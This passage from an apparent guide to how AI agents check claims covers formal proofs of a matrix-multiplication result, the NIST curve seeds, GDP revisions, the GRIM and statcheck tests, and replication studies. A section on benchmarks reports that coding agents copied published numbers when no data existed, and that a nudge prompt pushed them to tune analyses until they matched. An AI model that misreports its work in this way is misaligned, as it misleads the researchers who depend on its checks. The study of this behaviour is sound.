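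The theorem combines two claims. The first is that there are methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. OpenAI released a proof of this on October 2, and several mathematicians soon produced their own. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes out an algorithm. The second claim is that no method can do better, which concerns every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Three of the mathematicians who re-proved the October result also showed that its style of argument could never get below 9/4, but this left open whether a different approach could.

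OpenAI's 111-page manuscript of November 24 closed the gap. It assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and shows how to use that algorithm to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating the step would make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists.

Maier read the short Lean file that states the theorem. It defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from the matrix entries and constants, and charges one unit for each operation. The output has to equal the matrix product exactly. The exponent is the greatest lower bound of the growth rates that such programs can achieve, and the theorem is that it equals 9/4 over every field. (A field is a number system with the usual four operations, such as the real numbers.)

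This differs from the manuscript's main theorem, which also allows division. Maier cites a 1973 result by Volker Strassen that divisions can be removed without changing the exponent if the field is infinite. Including division over finite fields requires another argument. The manuscript also gives a bound for each size, which the Lean proof does not cover.

| Claim | Does OpenAI's Lean proof cover it? | What else a reader relies on |
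|---|---|---|
| The exponent is 9/4 without division | Yes | The definitions in the file |
| The exponent is 9/4 with division | Not directly | Strassen's result for infinite fields; the manuscript for the rest |
| Every n × n product takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions | No | The manuscript |
| Computers will multiply matrices faster | No | Nothing in the theorem implies it |

For n = 256, the lower bound is 131,072 multiplications or divisions, only twice the number of entries in the answer. The schoolbook method uses almost 17 million multiplications. An exponent describes growth as n increases without limit, so it doesn't show which method is fastest for a matrix of a given size.

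*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that a website, not Maier, ran the proof through Lean on December 5. The site rebuilt 257,771 lines of Lean and passed the result through two separately written checkers, one in C++ and one in Rust, so a bug in one would be less likely to matter. It found only the three standard axioms and no use of "sorry". An agent with enough computing time could repeat the build instead of trusting the site.

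The audit also dealt with a consequence of the manuscript that OpenAI had left in prose, a lower limit on the size of any ordinary logic circuit that detects repeated words in a list. OpenAI's Lean proof covered only the more specialized networks, so the site wrote and checked a translation from circuits to networks. A theorem that every circuit for a job must be large would be empty if the formal definition allowed no circuit to do the job. To rule out this even-prime problem, the site constructed a working circuit for every relevant list size. It also submitted two deliberately bad inputs, and the checker rejected both.

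A formal proof of one result is little evidence that other results in the same collection are correct. When OpenAI announced the collection in October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that about 42% of the top-level results had one by late November (*AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核*, 2026). Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts in October because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof. An agent that reads "OpenAI's results are formally verified" should check whether the particular result has a formal proof.

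### Regenerating the seeds of a cryptographic standard

Computation can sometimes settle what happened in the past. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that many websites now rely on for digital signatures. Each curve came from a 20-byte "seed", which a scrambling function called SHA-1 turned into a number that fixed part of the equation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

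The scrambling stops anyone from choosing a curve and working backwards to its seed. But the NSA could have tried many seeds and kept one whose curve had a weakness only it knew about. There was some reason for suspicion, because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. The best available account of the seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made them in 1997 by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People searched for the phrase for years.

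In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found the real source of the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the procedure. Someone had started drand48, a standard random number generator, with the number of seconds since the beginning of 1970, as read from the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes of output at a time and tried each batch as a seed until one gave a valid curve. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a new program to test this. With the clock at 1:52:34 a.m. UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd batch is the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Six clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998 produce ten published seeds, including those of all five main NIST curves of this type.

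Coincidence cannot plausibly explain the ten matching seeds. drand48 has 48 bits of internal memory, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible batches of 20 bytes. If a seed had come from somewhere else, such as a scrambled joke, the chance that drand48 could produce it would be one in 2¹¹², or about one in 5 × 10³³. This is f for a single seed, and it already allows for a search through every possible starting value.

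All six starting values correspond to times in 1997 or 1998, around when Solinas was supposed to have been at work. Only 1.5% of the roughly 4.3 billion values the generator accepts fall in that period, so this is good evidence that the six were clock readings.

Valsorda's program needs only the published seeds and a standard generator, so nobody has to trust Anthropic, the NSA or anyone's memory to accept the match. Readers still have to take Anthropic's word for how Claude found the answer, as with the Jacobian counterexample.

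The match doesn't prove that the NSA ran the program only once, because someone could have tried many clock readings and picked the curve they preferred. Valsorda counts about 63 million seconds in two years. If the agency could also pick any of the first 16 suitable curves from each second, it had roughly a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The best-known proposal for how the NSA might have rigged a curve, from the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, used 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options, so the new evidence rules it out.

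It doesn't rule out a more common weakness. If one curve in a million had a flaw known only to the NSA, a billion options would include about a thousand flawed curves. The argument against such a flaw is older and less direct. In 2015, the cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that outside researchers would probably have found it in more than 15 years of study, and researchers have now had 25 years.

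We also can't learn from the seeds what anyone at the NSA intended, or why the agency never explained them. Some details of the procedure are still unknown too. Valsorda's program finds about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others were left out, though a bug is one possibility. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that one seed from a less popular family of curves remains unexplained, as do most of the "base points", the standard starting points for calculations on each curve. If someone did choose among the valid seeds by hand, Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves per clock reading should more than account for that choice.

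## Checking figures against primary data

An agent can check a published figure, such as an economy's growth rate, by going back to the primary data (the records behind the figure) and repeating the calculation, but it still depends on somebody's measurements. For official statistics, the individual survey responses and tax returns are usually confidential, so the agent has to start from the totals that the agency publishes.

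### Recomputing a growth rate

Suppose a news article from early November 2026 reports that the US economy grew 3.4% in the third quarter. The agent should first find the original source, in case the article miscopied the number or left out a qualification. *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), a release from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), states that real gross domestic product (GDP) increased at an annual rate of 3.4% in July, August and September. "Real" means that BEA has removed the effect of inflation. An "annual rate" is how much GDP would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace.

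The agent then needs a series that matches on all these points. St. Louis Fed's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) reproduces BEA's levels of real GDP. BEA adjusts them for inflation, expressing them in "chained 2017 dollars", and for seasonal patterns such as holiday shopping. The October version put the third quarter at $24,611.077 billion and the second at $24,408.011 billion. Dividing the later level by the earlier one and compounding over four quarters gives

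24,611.077 / 24,408.011 = 1.00832

1.00832⁴ = 1.0337

That is growth of 3.37%, which rounds to 3.4%, so the claim passes. But there are other ways to measure growth in the same quarter:

| Measure | Growth, October data |
|---|---|
| Real GDP, from the previous quarter | 0.8% |
| Real GDP, from the previous quarter, at an annual rate | 3.4% |
| Real GDP, from a year earlier | 2.1% |
| GDP including inflation, from the previous quarter, at an annual rate | 5.6% |

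An article could describe any of these as the growth of the US economy, and an agent that picks the wrong one will reject a true claim. The units can mislead too, because the levels are also at annual rates. A level of $24.6 trillion means the US produced about a quarter of that in goods and services over three months. An agent that noticed the label might assume the growth between two levels was already annualized, skip the compounding, and get 0.8%.

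The agent also has to allow for rounding. A published 3.4% could be anything from 3.35% to 3.45%, and rounded inputs widen the margin. If the agent starts from BEA's quarterly rate of 0.8%, compounding over four quarters gives 3.2%. But the unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.75% to 0.85%, which compounds to between 3.0% and 3.4%, so the mismatch doesn't imply an error.

### Figures that change after publication

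On November 25, BEA revised the 3.4% figure to 4.3%. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the change mainly to higher estimates of investment and consumer spending. The early November article was correct when it came out but is now out of date. An agent that compares the article with the current series will wrongly conclude that the journalist made a mistake.

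The revision looks large because a small change in the level has a big effect on an annualized growth rate. If BEA left the second-quarter level unchanged, growth of 4.3% implies a third-quarter level of about $24,666 billion, only 0.2% above the October estimate.

An agent can easily pick up the wrong version of a figure. BEA warns that once a newer release is out, the table links in an older release lead to the latest data, while the original data stay available in an archive. A reader who follows October's links in December therefore gets November's numbers. ALFRED, a database run by the St. Louis Fed (2026), stores each version of a series by date. Figures for older quarters also change. BEA (2026) first estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0%, but by November ALFRED showed 2.5%. An agent should check a claim against the version that was current when the author wrote it,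 then see whether the figure has changed since.

Revisions can even reverse the direction of a change. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported a small fall in employment, based on the first estimate for that month. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) puts the average revision between the first and third estimates in 2025 at 53,000 jobs, up or down, so November could easily turn out to be a gain. It would be safer to report that job growth was close to zero than that employers cut jobs.

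PBS News reports that the same release lowered the figures for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs, while Econbrowser gives 135,000. An agent can settle this from the monthly figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000* (2026). September's gain fell from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, reductions of 57,000 and 21,000 that total 78,000. Counting September's revision twice would give exactly 135,000, which may explain Econbrowser's figure.

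### Averages that cannot exist

Many studies publish only averages, and authors often don't share the data behind them. Sometimes the average alone reveals an error. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives a made-up example in which 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the reported mean is 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number, but 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of answers can give 5.19.

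To run the test, an agent multiplies the mean by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of people, and rounds to as many decimals as the paper gives. If the result differs from the published mean, the paper contains a mistake or leaves something out.

With 28 people, a mean can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so a random typing error has about a 28% chance of passing (f ≈ 0.28 in the earlier notation). That chance rises to 75% with 75 people, and with 100 or more the test is useless for means with two decimals. Checking more than one mean helps. If a paper with 75 people contains six mistyped means, the chance that all six pass is 0.75⁶, or about 18%. Averaging several questions into one score weakens the test in the same way as adding people, so 25 people answering five questions count as 125.

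The method can test percentages with one decimal place for groups of up to 1,000, which makes it useful for opinion polls. For example, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

A failed test doesn't reveal what went wrong. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the mean could be 140/27, which does round to 5.19. The answers may not all be whole numbers either, as when someone in an experiment offers another player $1.50. And some software rounds 3.125 to 3.12 instead of 3.13, so Brown and Heathers accept both. (Their preprint says that a total of 297 from 88 people gives 3.125. It gives 3.375, and the correct total is 275.)

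Brown and Heathers collected 260 recent psychology articles and could apply the test to 71 of them. Of those, 36 had at least one mean that appeared impossible, and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and authors who share their data may differ from those who don't. GRIMMER extends the test to standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are. According to *GRIMMER basics*, a guide to the scrutiny software, which runs both tests, the standard deviation must be achievable with whole-number answers that add up to one of the totals GRIM allows.

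### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. For common statistical tests, anyone can calculate it from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which usually depend on the sample size. The program statcheck finds these numbers in an article, recalculates the p-value and compares it with the printed one. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, gives the invented example "F(1,23)=4.5, p=.23". The correct p-value is 0.045, which changes the result from non-significant to significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

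Statcheck allows for rounding. *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do* explains that a reported t of 2.35 could be anything from about 2.345 to 2.354, and that statcheck accepts any p-value that fits that range.

Statcheck checks only whether the numbers in a reported test result agree with one another. The Kool-Aid paper reports "t(53) = 3.56, p < .001". That result is consistent, so it would pass even though the mean of 5.19 is impossible.

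Published estimates of statcheck's accuracy look contradictory. Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues (2017) found in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* that it caught between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistent results and correctly passed between 96% and 100% of consistent ones, depending on the settings. But Schmidt's critique, *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016, later updated), calculates from their data that it caught only 52%. Out of 1,120 tests, statcheck correctly flagged 29, wrongly flagged 19, missed an estimated 27 errors, and did not recognize 435 tests.

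The difference seems to come from the tests that statcheck could not read. Catching 29 of 34 errors gives 85.3%, so it probably missed only about five among the tests it did read. If the 435 unread tests contained errors at the same rate, that would add about 22 missed errors, for a total of 27. An agent that uses statcheck should treat any result it could not read as unchecked. A clean report may mean that statcheck read very little. Böschen shows that a semicolon in place of a comma is enough to make it skip a result.

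Schmidt's main objection is that statcheck raises false alarms. Researchers often raise a p-value to allow for running several tests or for data that violate an assumption, but still print the original test statistic and degrees of freedom. In one of Schmidt's own papers, statcheck flagged 18 of the 86 results it recognized, of which four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. If the paper had left out a necessary correction, the numbers would have matched. Nuijten and colleagues found that such corrections were more common than they had first estimated, but did not explain the high overall rate of inconsistencies in psychology.

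### Language models as error finders

A language model can read results in any layout and look for corrections in the methods section, so an agent can avoid many of statcheck's problems. But reading alone is not very reliable. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, both well behind current ones, on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large found 67% of p-value errors and invalid statistical claims but only 36% of contradictions between numbers. Qwen2.5-VL found 28% and 1%. Neither model noticed any case where the text reversed a trend. A prompt that emphasized verification raised Pixtral-Large's overall detection rate to 25%, from 14% or 18% depending on whether it saw the figures.

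Running code seems to help an AI agent check a paper's calculations. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 preprints and compared twelve reviewing systems. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, was better at finding mathematical and numerical errors than a single call to Claude.

Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to write the errors in *FLAWS*, their benchmark of 713 cases, so it could favor the kinds of mistakes that models readily generate.

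### When the data themselves are wrong

The recomputed 3.4% depends on BEA's levels, so it would still match if the levels were wrong. The St. Louis Fed gets its numbers from BEA, so it adds no independent evidence. A dataset is itself someone's account of what they measured and how. BEA's estimates also involve judgment. For one first-quarter estimate, for example, BEA adjusted the price index for legal services in January and March but not in February. An agent can't learn from recomputing the growth rate whether that was a good decision, or whether the businesses that answered the surveys were typical of those that did not.

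A second measurement of the same thing is a better test. Gross domestic income (GDI) adds up what people and businesses earn instead of what they buy, and should in principle equal GDP. BEA put real GDI growth in the third quarter at 4.4%, close to the 4.3% for GDP, though the same agency produces both figures. For jobs, the payroll company ADP publishes its own figures. According to Econbrowser, private hiring has slowed in both ADP's series and the government's.

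Fabricated data can match a paper's figures perfectly, but the raw file sometimes shows signs of fabrication. In 2012, researchers reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom. One of their experiments used odometer readings from customers of a car insurer. In 2021, the blog Data Colada examined the spreadsheet. Real mileage clusters around typical values, with a few people driving much more, but these customers were spread almost evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, and none had driven further. About half of the initial odometer readings were in a different font from the rest, and they looked like copies of the other half with a random number of up to 1,000 added. Recalculating the averages from the spreadsheet would not have revealed these problems. The journal retracted the paper that year.

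Data Colada could detect the fabrication because whoever did it was careless. A more careful person could start with a real dataset, raise some of the answers in one group, and calculate every published figure from the altered file. The means would pass GRIM because they came from whole-number answers, the p-values would pass statcheck, and the distribution would look natural because most of the data would be real.

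Inventing only the summary figures is riskier than inventing the whole data file. Researchers calculate test statistics from unrounded data, so the published statistics often differ slightly from what the rounded means would give. Brown and Heathers note that if the two match exactly, and one of the means is impossible, someone may have typed invented means into an online calculator. In the Kool-Aid example, the impossible means give exactly the reported t of 3.56. But someone who invents the whole file can avoid this too. To catch them, an investigator would need either a new experiment or records outside the fabricator's control, such as the insurer's own files.

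## Rerunning and replicating published studies

There are three ways to retest a published study. Suppose a study of voters in one city reports that a text-message reminder raised turnout by 4 percentage points. In a reproduction, an agent runs the original analysis on the original data and checks whether it also gets 4 points. In a robustness test, it analyzes the same data in another reasonable way, for example by adjusting for age or leaving out people who had moved. In a replication, somebody sends reminders to new voters in another election and counts how many vote. Replication is the most demanding of the three, but it might expose a carefully fabricated dataset.

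| Test | Data | Analysis | What a failure counts against | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same | Same | The authors reported their result correctly | Whether the data and the analysis were any good |
| Robustness test | Same | Different | The result doesn't depend on the authors' choices | Whether the data are sound; whether the effect exists elsewhere |
| Replication | New | Same or similar | The effect exists beyond the original sample | Whether both studies share a flaw |

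If the reproduction gives 2 points instead of 4, the authors may have made a mistake, but reminders may still work. A failed replication is more direct evidence about whether reminders work, but it is harder to interpret because the voters, the election and the messages may all differ from those in the original study.

### How often published results pass

The best evidence on all three tests comes from SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, sampling claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields such as economics, psychology and education. *Nature* published the main results in April 2026.

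Most reproductions could not be attempted because the data were unavailable. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers, first in the papers and online, then by emailing the authors. The team obtained the authors' data for 144 papers, or 24%. The rate was about 54% in political science and 39% in economics, but only 3% in education. Journal rules may explain part of the difference. Data were available for 16% of papers in journals without a sharing policy and 66% in journals that required authors to share both data and code. Just over half of the 62 journals required data sharing by mid-2025, up from 27% in 2018, so newer papers should be easier for agents to check.

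Medical researchers seem to share even less. *Evaluating the reproducibility and verifiability of nutrition research* cites a review in which 8% of studies included a statement that their data were public, but the data were available for only 2%. Another team requested the data behind nearly 1,800 publications that listed them as available on reasonable request, and received them in 6.8% of cases. An agent should therefore treat "data available on request" as an unverified claim until it receives the data. The nutrition researchers tried to check 18 studies of potatoes and colorectal cancer. They got access to the data behind two, and had to travel abroad for one of them.

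SCORE's analysts assessed 143 papers and reproduced 53.6% of them precisely, meaning every statistic they checked matched. They reproduced 73.5% at least approximately, with effects within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05. The allowance for p-values is generous enough that a result could go from 0.03 to 0.06, losing its statistical significance, and still count as approximately reproduced.

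Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared:

| What the analysts had | Reproduced precisely | Reproduced at least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 77% | 91% |
| The authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Only public sources, such as census files | 11% | 38% |

(The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript, in which the figures for the top row are two or three points lower.)

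Failures in the bottom row are weak evidence against a paper, because an analyst who rebuilds a dataset from census files has to guess at steps the paper doesn't describe, and may guess wrong. SCORE could confirm, even approximately, only 17.5% of all 600 papers. Most of the others may be accurate, but an outsider can't tell whether they are.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested one claim from each of 100 studies by having at least five analysts independently reanalyze the data. In 34% of the reanalyses, the effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and in 57% it was within 0.2. But 74% led to the same conclusion as the original study, while 24% were inconclusive or found no effect and 2% found the opposite effect. The direction of a published effect is therefore usually safer to repeat than its size.

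Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, that 72% of significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction in robustness checks. An agent could run dozens of such checks in an afternoon, but they might vary less than checks chosen by five people because a single model would choose them all.

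### What a replication can show

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers and succeeded with 151, or 55.1%. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. For another 98 claims, the replication found no significant effect, and for 24 it found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. Some papers contributed several claims, and if each paper counts equally, the success rate is 49.3%.

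The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most lenient criterion pools the original result with the new one, so it is hardly an independent test, because a strong original can make up for a weak replication. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error. A large, precise replication can find a real effect and still fail this test if the effect is somewhat smaller than the original. An agent that reports a study "replicated" should therefore name the criterion.

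Effects tended to shrink, with a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the typical effect went from explaining about 6% of the variation to 1%.

Some replications probably fail because the effect, though real, is small. Tyner and colleagues made their studies large enough to have a median 99.6% chance of detecting effects of the size originally reported. But original estimates are often too high, partly because journals favor significant results. The median replication had 545 participants or other units. A study of that size would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.25, but it would detect one of 0.10 only about 65% of the time.

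A well-designed replication is still a strong check. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the replication has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect (s = 0.9). If there is no effect, the usual significance threshold gives a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction (f = 0.025). A successful replication then raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 97%, and a failed one lowers it to 9%.

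These figures apply to the claim that a pattern exists, not to the authors' explanation of it. If the people who signed up for text reminders were already keener to vote, a replication that recruits in the same way will find the same misleading difference. Tyner and colleagues also point out that no replication is exact. If a 2009 study showed people a picture of President Obama, a replication today might use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of the picture mattered, and researchers can disagree about that.

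Passing one of the three tests does little to predict whether a study will pass the others. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. An agent that has reproduced every number in a paper has therefore learned little about whether the finding would replicate.

### Agents that rerun the authors' code

Early agents were poor at reproducing studies. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, recall that the best agent passed 19% of the hardest tasks on CORE-Bench when that benchmark appeared in 2024. On PaperBench, which tests whether agents can redo machine-learning research, the best agent scored 27%, compared with 41% for human experts.

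Alizadeh and colleagues built a benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They wrote 211 tasks from these results, such as reporting a coefficient to three decimal places or finding which measure in a chart has the highest value. They removed saved results, names and titles from the files, and blocked the agents from searching the web.

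Another ten tasks were impossible because the authors had not shared the necessary data. For example, a study of cheating in online surveys had a German and an American sample, but the authors had posted only the German one. An agent should find that 23.6% of the Germans cheated on at least one question, and answer "No Data" for the Americans.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the 221 tasks right, averaged over three runs. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. The gap was wider for whole papers, with Claude Code answering every question correctly for 78.0% of them and Codex for 35.8%. Both models are well behind current ones.

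Codex often got stuck before it reached the statistics. Some scripts pointed to folders on the original author's computer, and others needed Stata, a commercial program that wasn't installed. Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, while Claude Code always found a way to run the analysis. When Codex did answer, it was right only 75.5% of the time.

These scores roughly estimate s, the chance that a result passes if the code really does produce it. They don't show that 93% of social science results are reproducible, because the researchers had already removed those that weren't. A low s makes failures hard to interpret. Suppose 77% of results are reproducible, the share in SCORE when analysts had both data and code, and that an agent wrongly confirms 5% of the rest. If an agent as accurate as Claude Code fails to reproduce a result, there is a 19% chance that the result is reproducible.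 For an agent as accurate as Codex, the chance is 57%, so the agent is more likely to be at fault than the paper.

### Why an agent should not see the answer first

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test with the original paper's PDF in the folder. They also ran a version that added a prompt nudging the agents to confirm the paper's results.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
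|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and PDF | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, PDF and nudge | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Giving the agents the paper's PDF slightly improved their overall accuracy but made them worse at recognizing impossible tasks. They tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing. Claude Code went from 30 correct answers out of 30 to 19, and Codex from 30 to 27. These rates are uncertain because there were only ten impossible tasks, each run three times. The tasks may also have been unusually easy without the PDF, since the examples explicitly offer "No Data" as an answer.

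The problem is hard to see in the overall score because an agent that always copied the published answer would get full marks on the other 211 tasks, where that answer is correct.

A copied number doesn't test a result, because it would be the same whatever the data contained. Suppose an agent that can't see the paper gets the published number 95% of the time when the code produces it and 5% of the time when it doesn't. A match then multiplies the odds that the result is reproducible by 19. If the agent can see the paper, suppose it copies the number in 30% of cases, regardless of what the code produces, and otherwise performs as before. It will report a match for 96.5% of reproducible results and 33.5% of irreproducible ones, so a match multiplies the odds by only about 2.9.

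An agent can also lose its independence from the paper while doing real calculations. If it looks for bugs only when its answer differs from the paper's, and stops once the two agree, it will tend to end up with the published number. Some of its corrections may be right, but it would have accepted a wrong calculation that happened to match.

The nudge encouraged this kind of search. The prompt, written as if by the project's lead researcher, asked the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper's. This resembles a robustness test, except that a proper robustness test also reports the analyses that disagree. Alizadeh and colleagues give the example of code that produces an effect of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08, when the paper reports 0.18 and 0.03. An agent could drop some participants or change the control variables until it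 reached 0.18, then report that it had confirmed the finding.

The prompt seems to have harmed Codex, whose score on the impossible tasks fell from 90% with the PDF alone to 60%. Claude Code did slightly better with the prompt, giving 21 correct answers instead of 19 with the PDF alone. Alizadeh and colleagues describe a fall from 100% to 70% for Claude Code, but they are comparing against runs in which it had no PDF. The prompt also helped Codex in one way: it gave up on only 0.5% of tasks, compared with 12.2% with the PDF alone, apparently because the pressure to find a matching result kept it working.

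However, the benchmark can't reveal much about whether an agent searched for a convenient analysis, because an agent that changed the statistical model until it reached the published number would be marked correct. A better test would include papers whose code produces a different number from the published one.

Even a paper's title may reveal enough for an agent to answer without running the code. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested Claude Code and Codex on 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench. With titles and author names visible, both agents got every task right. After the researchers removed them, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%, and the share of tasks Codex left unanswered rose from zero to 16.7%. Removing titles and names shouldn't stop code from running, so either the edits damaged some files or Codex had previously answered some tasks without running the code.

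A research agent has usually read a paper before deciding to check it. It could give the data and code to a second agent that hasn't seen the paper, save that agent's output, and only then compare the numbers with the paper's.

### Writing new code from the paper's text

Rerunning a study's original code also repeats any mistakes in it. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could instead write their own code from a description of the methods. A language model first extracted the methods from each paper and made blank copies of its tables. An agent then received the description, the blank tables and the original data, but not the paper, its results or its code. It wrote a program to fill in each table, and the researchers' software compared the results with the originals cell by cell.

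In early versions of the experiment, agents could see the published results and often copied them. Kohler and colleagues therefore hid the results, searched the agents' logs for forbidden files, and checked the new programs for answers typed in as plain numbers.

One study tested AI agents on 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already reproduced. For the three best agents on this measure, 85% to 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the published ones. For the best agent, GPT-5.4 running in the program OpenCode, more than 80% of coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value.

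Both standards are lenient. Guessing would get the sign right about half the time. A standard error measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, but both calculations here used the same sample, so ideally they should have matched exactly.

Most of the mismatches came from papers that didn't describe their methods fully, and fewer came from the agents' mistakes. A mismatch is therefore only weak evidence that the published number is wrong. But a match is stronger evidence that the number is right than a match from rerunning the original code.

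### Finding new data

Agents that can write an analysis from a description may still be unable to find the data for a replication. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 claims that human teams had tried to replicate for SCORE, 20 successfully and 19 unsuccessfully.

In 19 cases, the human team had used new data from the web, which the agents had to find. GPT-5 found at least one necessary source in 12 cases but all of them in only three, and no other model did better. The scoring is somewhat harsh, because an agent would get no credit for finding a different but suitable dataset. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer agents would probably search better.

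The researchers then gave the agents suitable data so that poor searches wouldn't affect the rest of the test. In the main comparison, the agents also had existing code, which they translated into Python if necessary. GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the humans on 30 of the 39 claims, and an older model, o3, on 26. Guessing would match the humans about half the time, and an agent with the right data and working code should agree with them nearly every time. Some errors arose because the Python translation gave different numbers from the original code. GPT-5 agreed with the humans less often when it had to write the code itself.

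### What stops an agent from replicating a study

Many replications need new participants. In SCORE, researchers collected new data for 98 of the 164 papers, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors hadn't used. The success rates were similar, at 47.8% and 51.4%. An agent could in principle attempt those 66 replications without recruiting anybody, if it could find the data.

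To replicate a study with human participants, an AI agent could write the questionnaire and plan the analysis. With money and permission, it might recruit people online. But it would need human help to test a teaching method in a school or take blood samples in a laboratory. Asking a language model to play the participants wouldn't be a replication, because its answers would come from its training, which may have included the original paper.

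Some data exist but are off limits, such as medical records that could identify patients or customer files that a company may refuse to release. Miske and colleagues note that some data centers let outside researchers analyze confidential records under supervision. This can help a human team that has a few months, but not an agent that has only a web browser and an hour.

Time and cost also limited SCORE. Of 1,500 papers eligible for replication, the researchers started work on 198 and finished 164. An agent can look for an existing replication, but it then relies on the replication team's account of the experiment.

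### Predicting whether a study would replicate

Forecasting whether a claim will replicate costs much less than replicating it. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two ways of collecting human forecasts that SCORE tested. In Replication Markets, people traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated, and the prices served as predictions. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim, and the researchers combined the participants' estimates.

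The markets classified 73% of claims correctly and repliCATS 68%. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, so if one claim replicated and another didn't, the forecasts ranked the successful one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results come from only 37 replications, but they are consistent with earlier studies.

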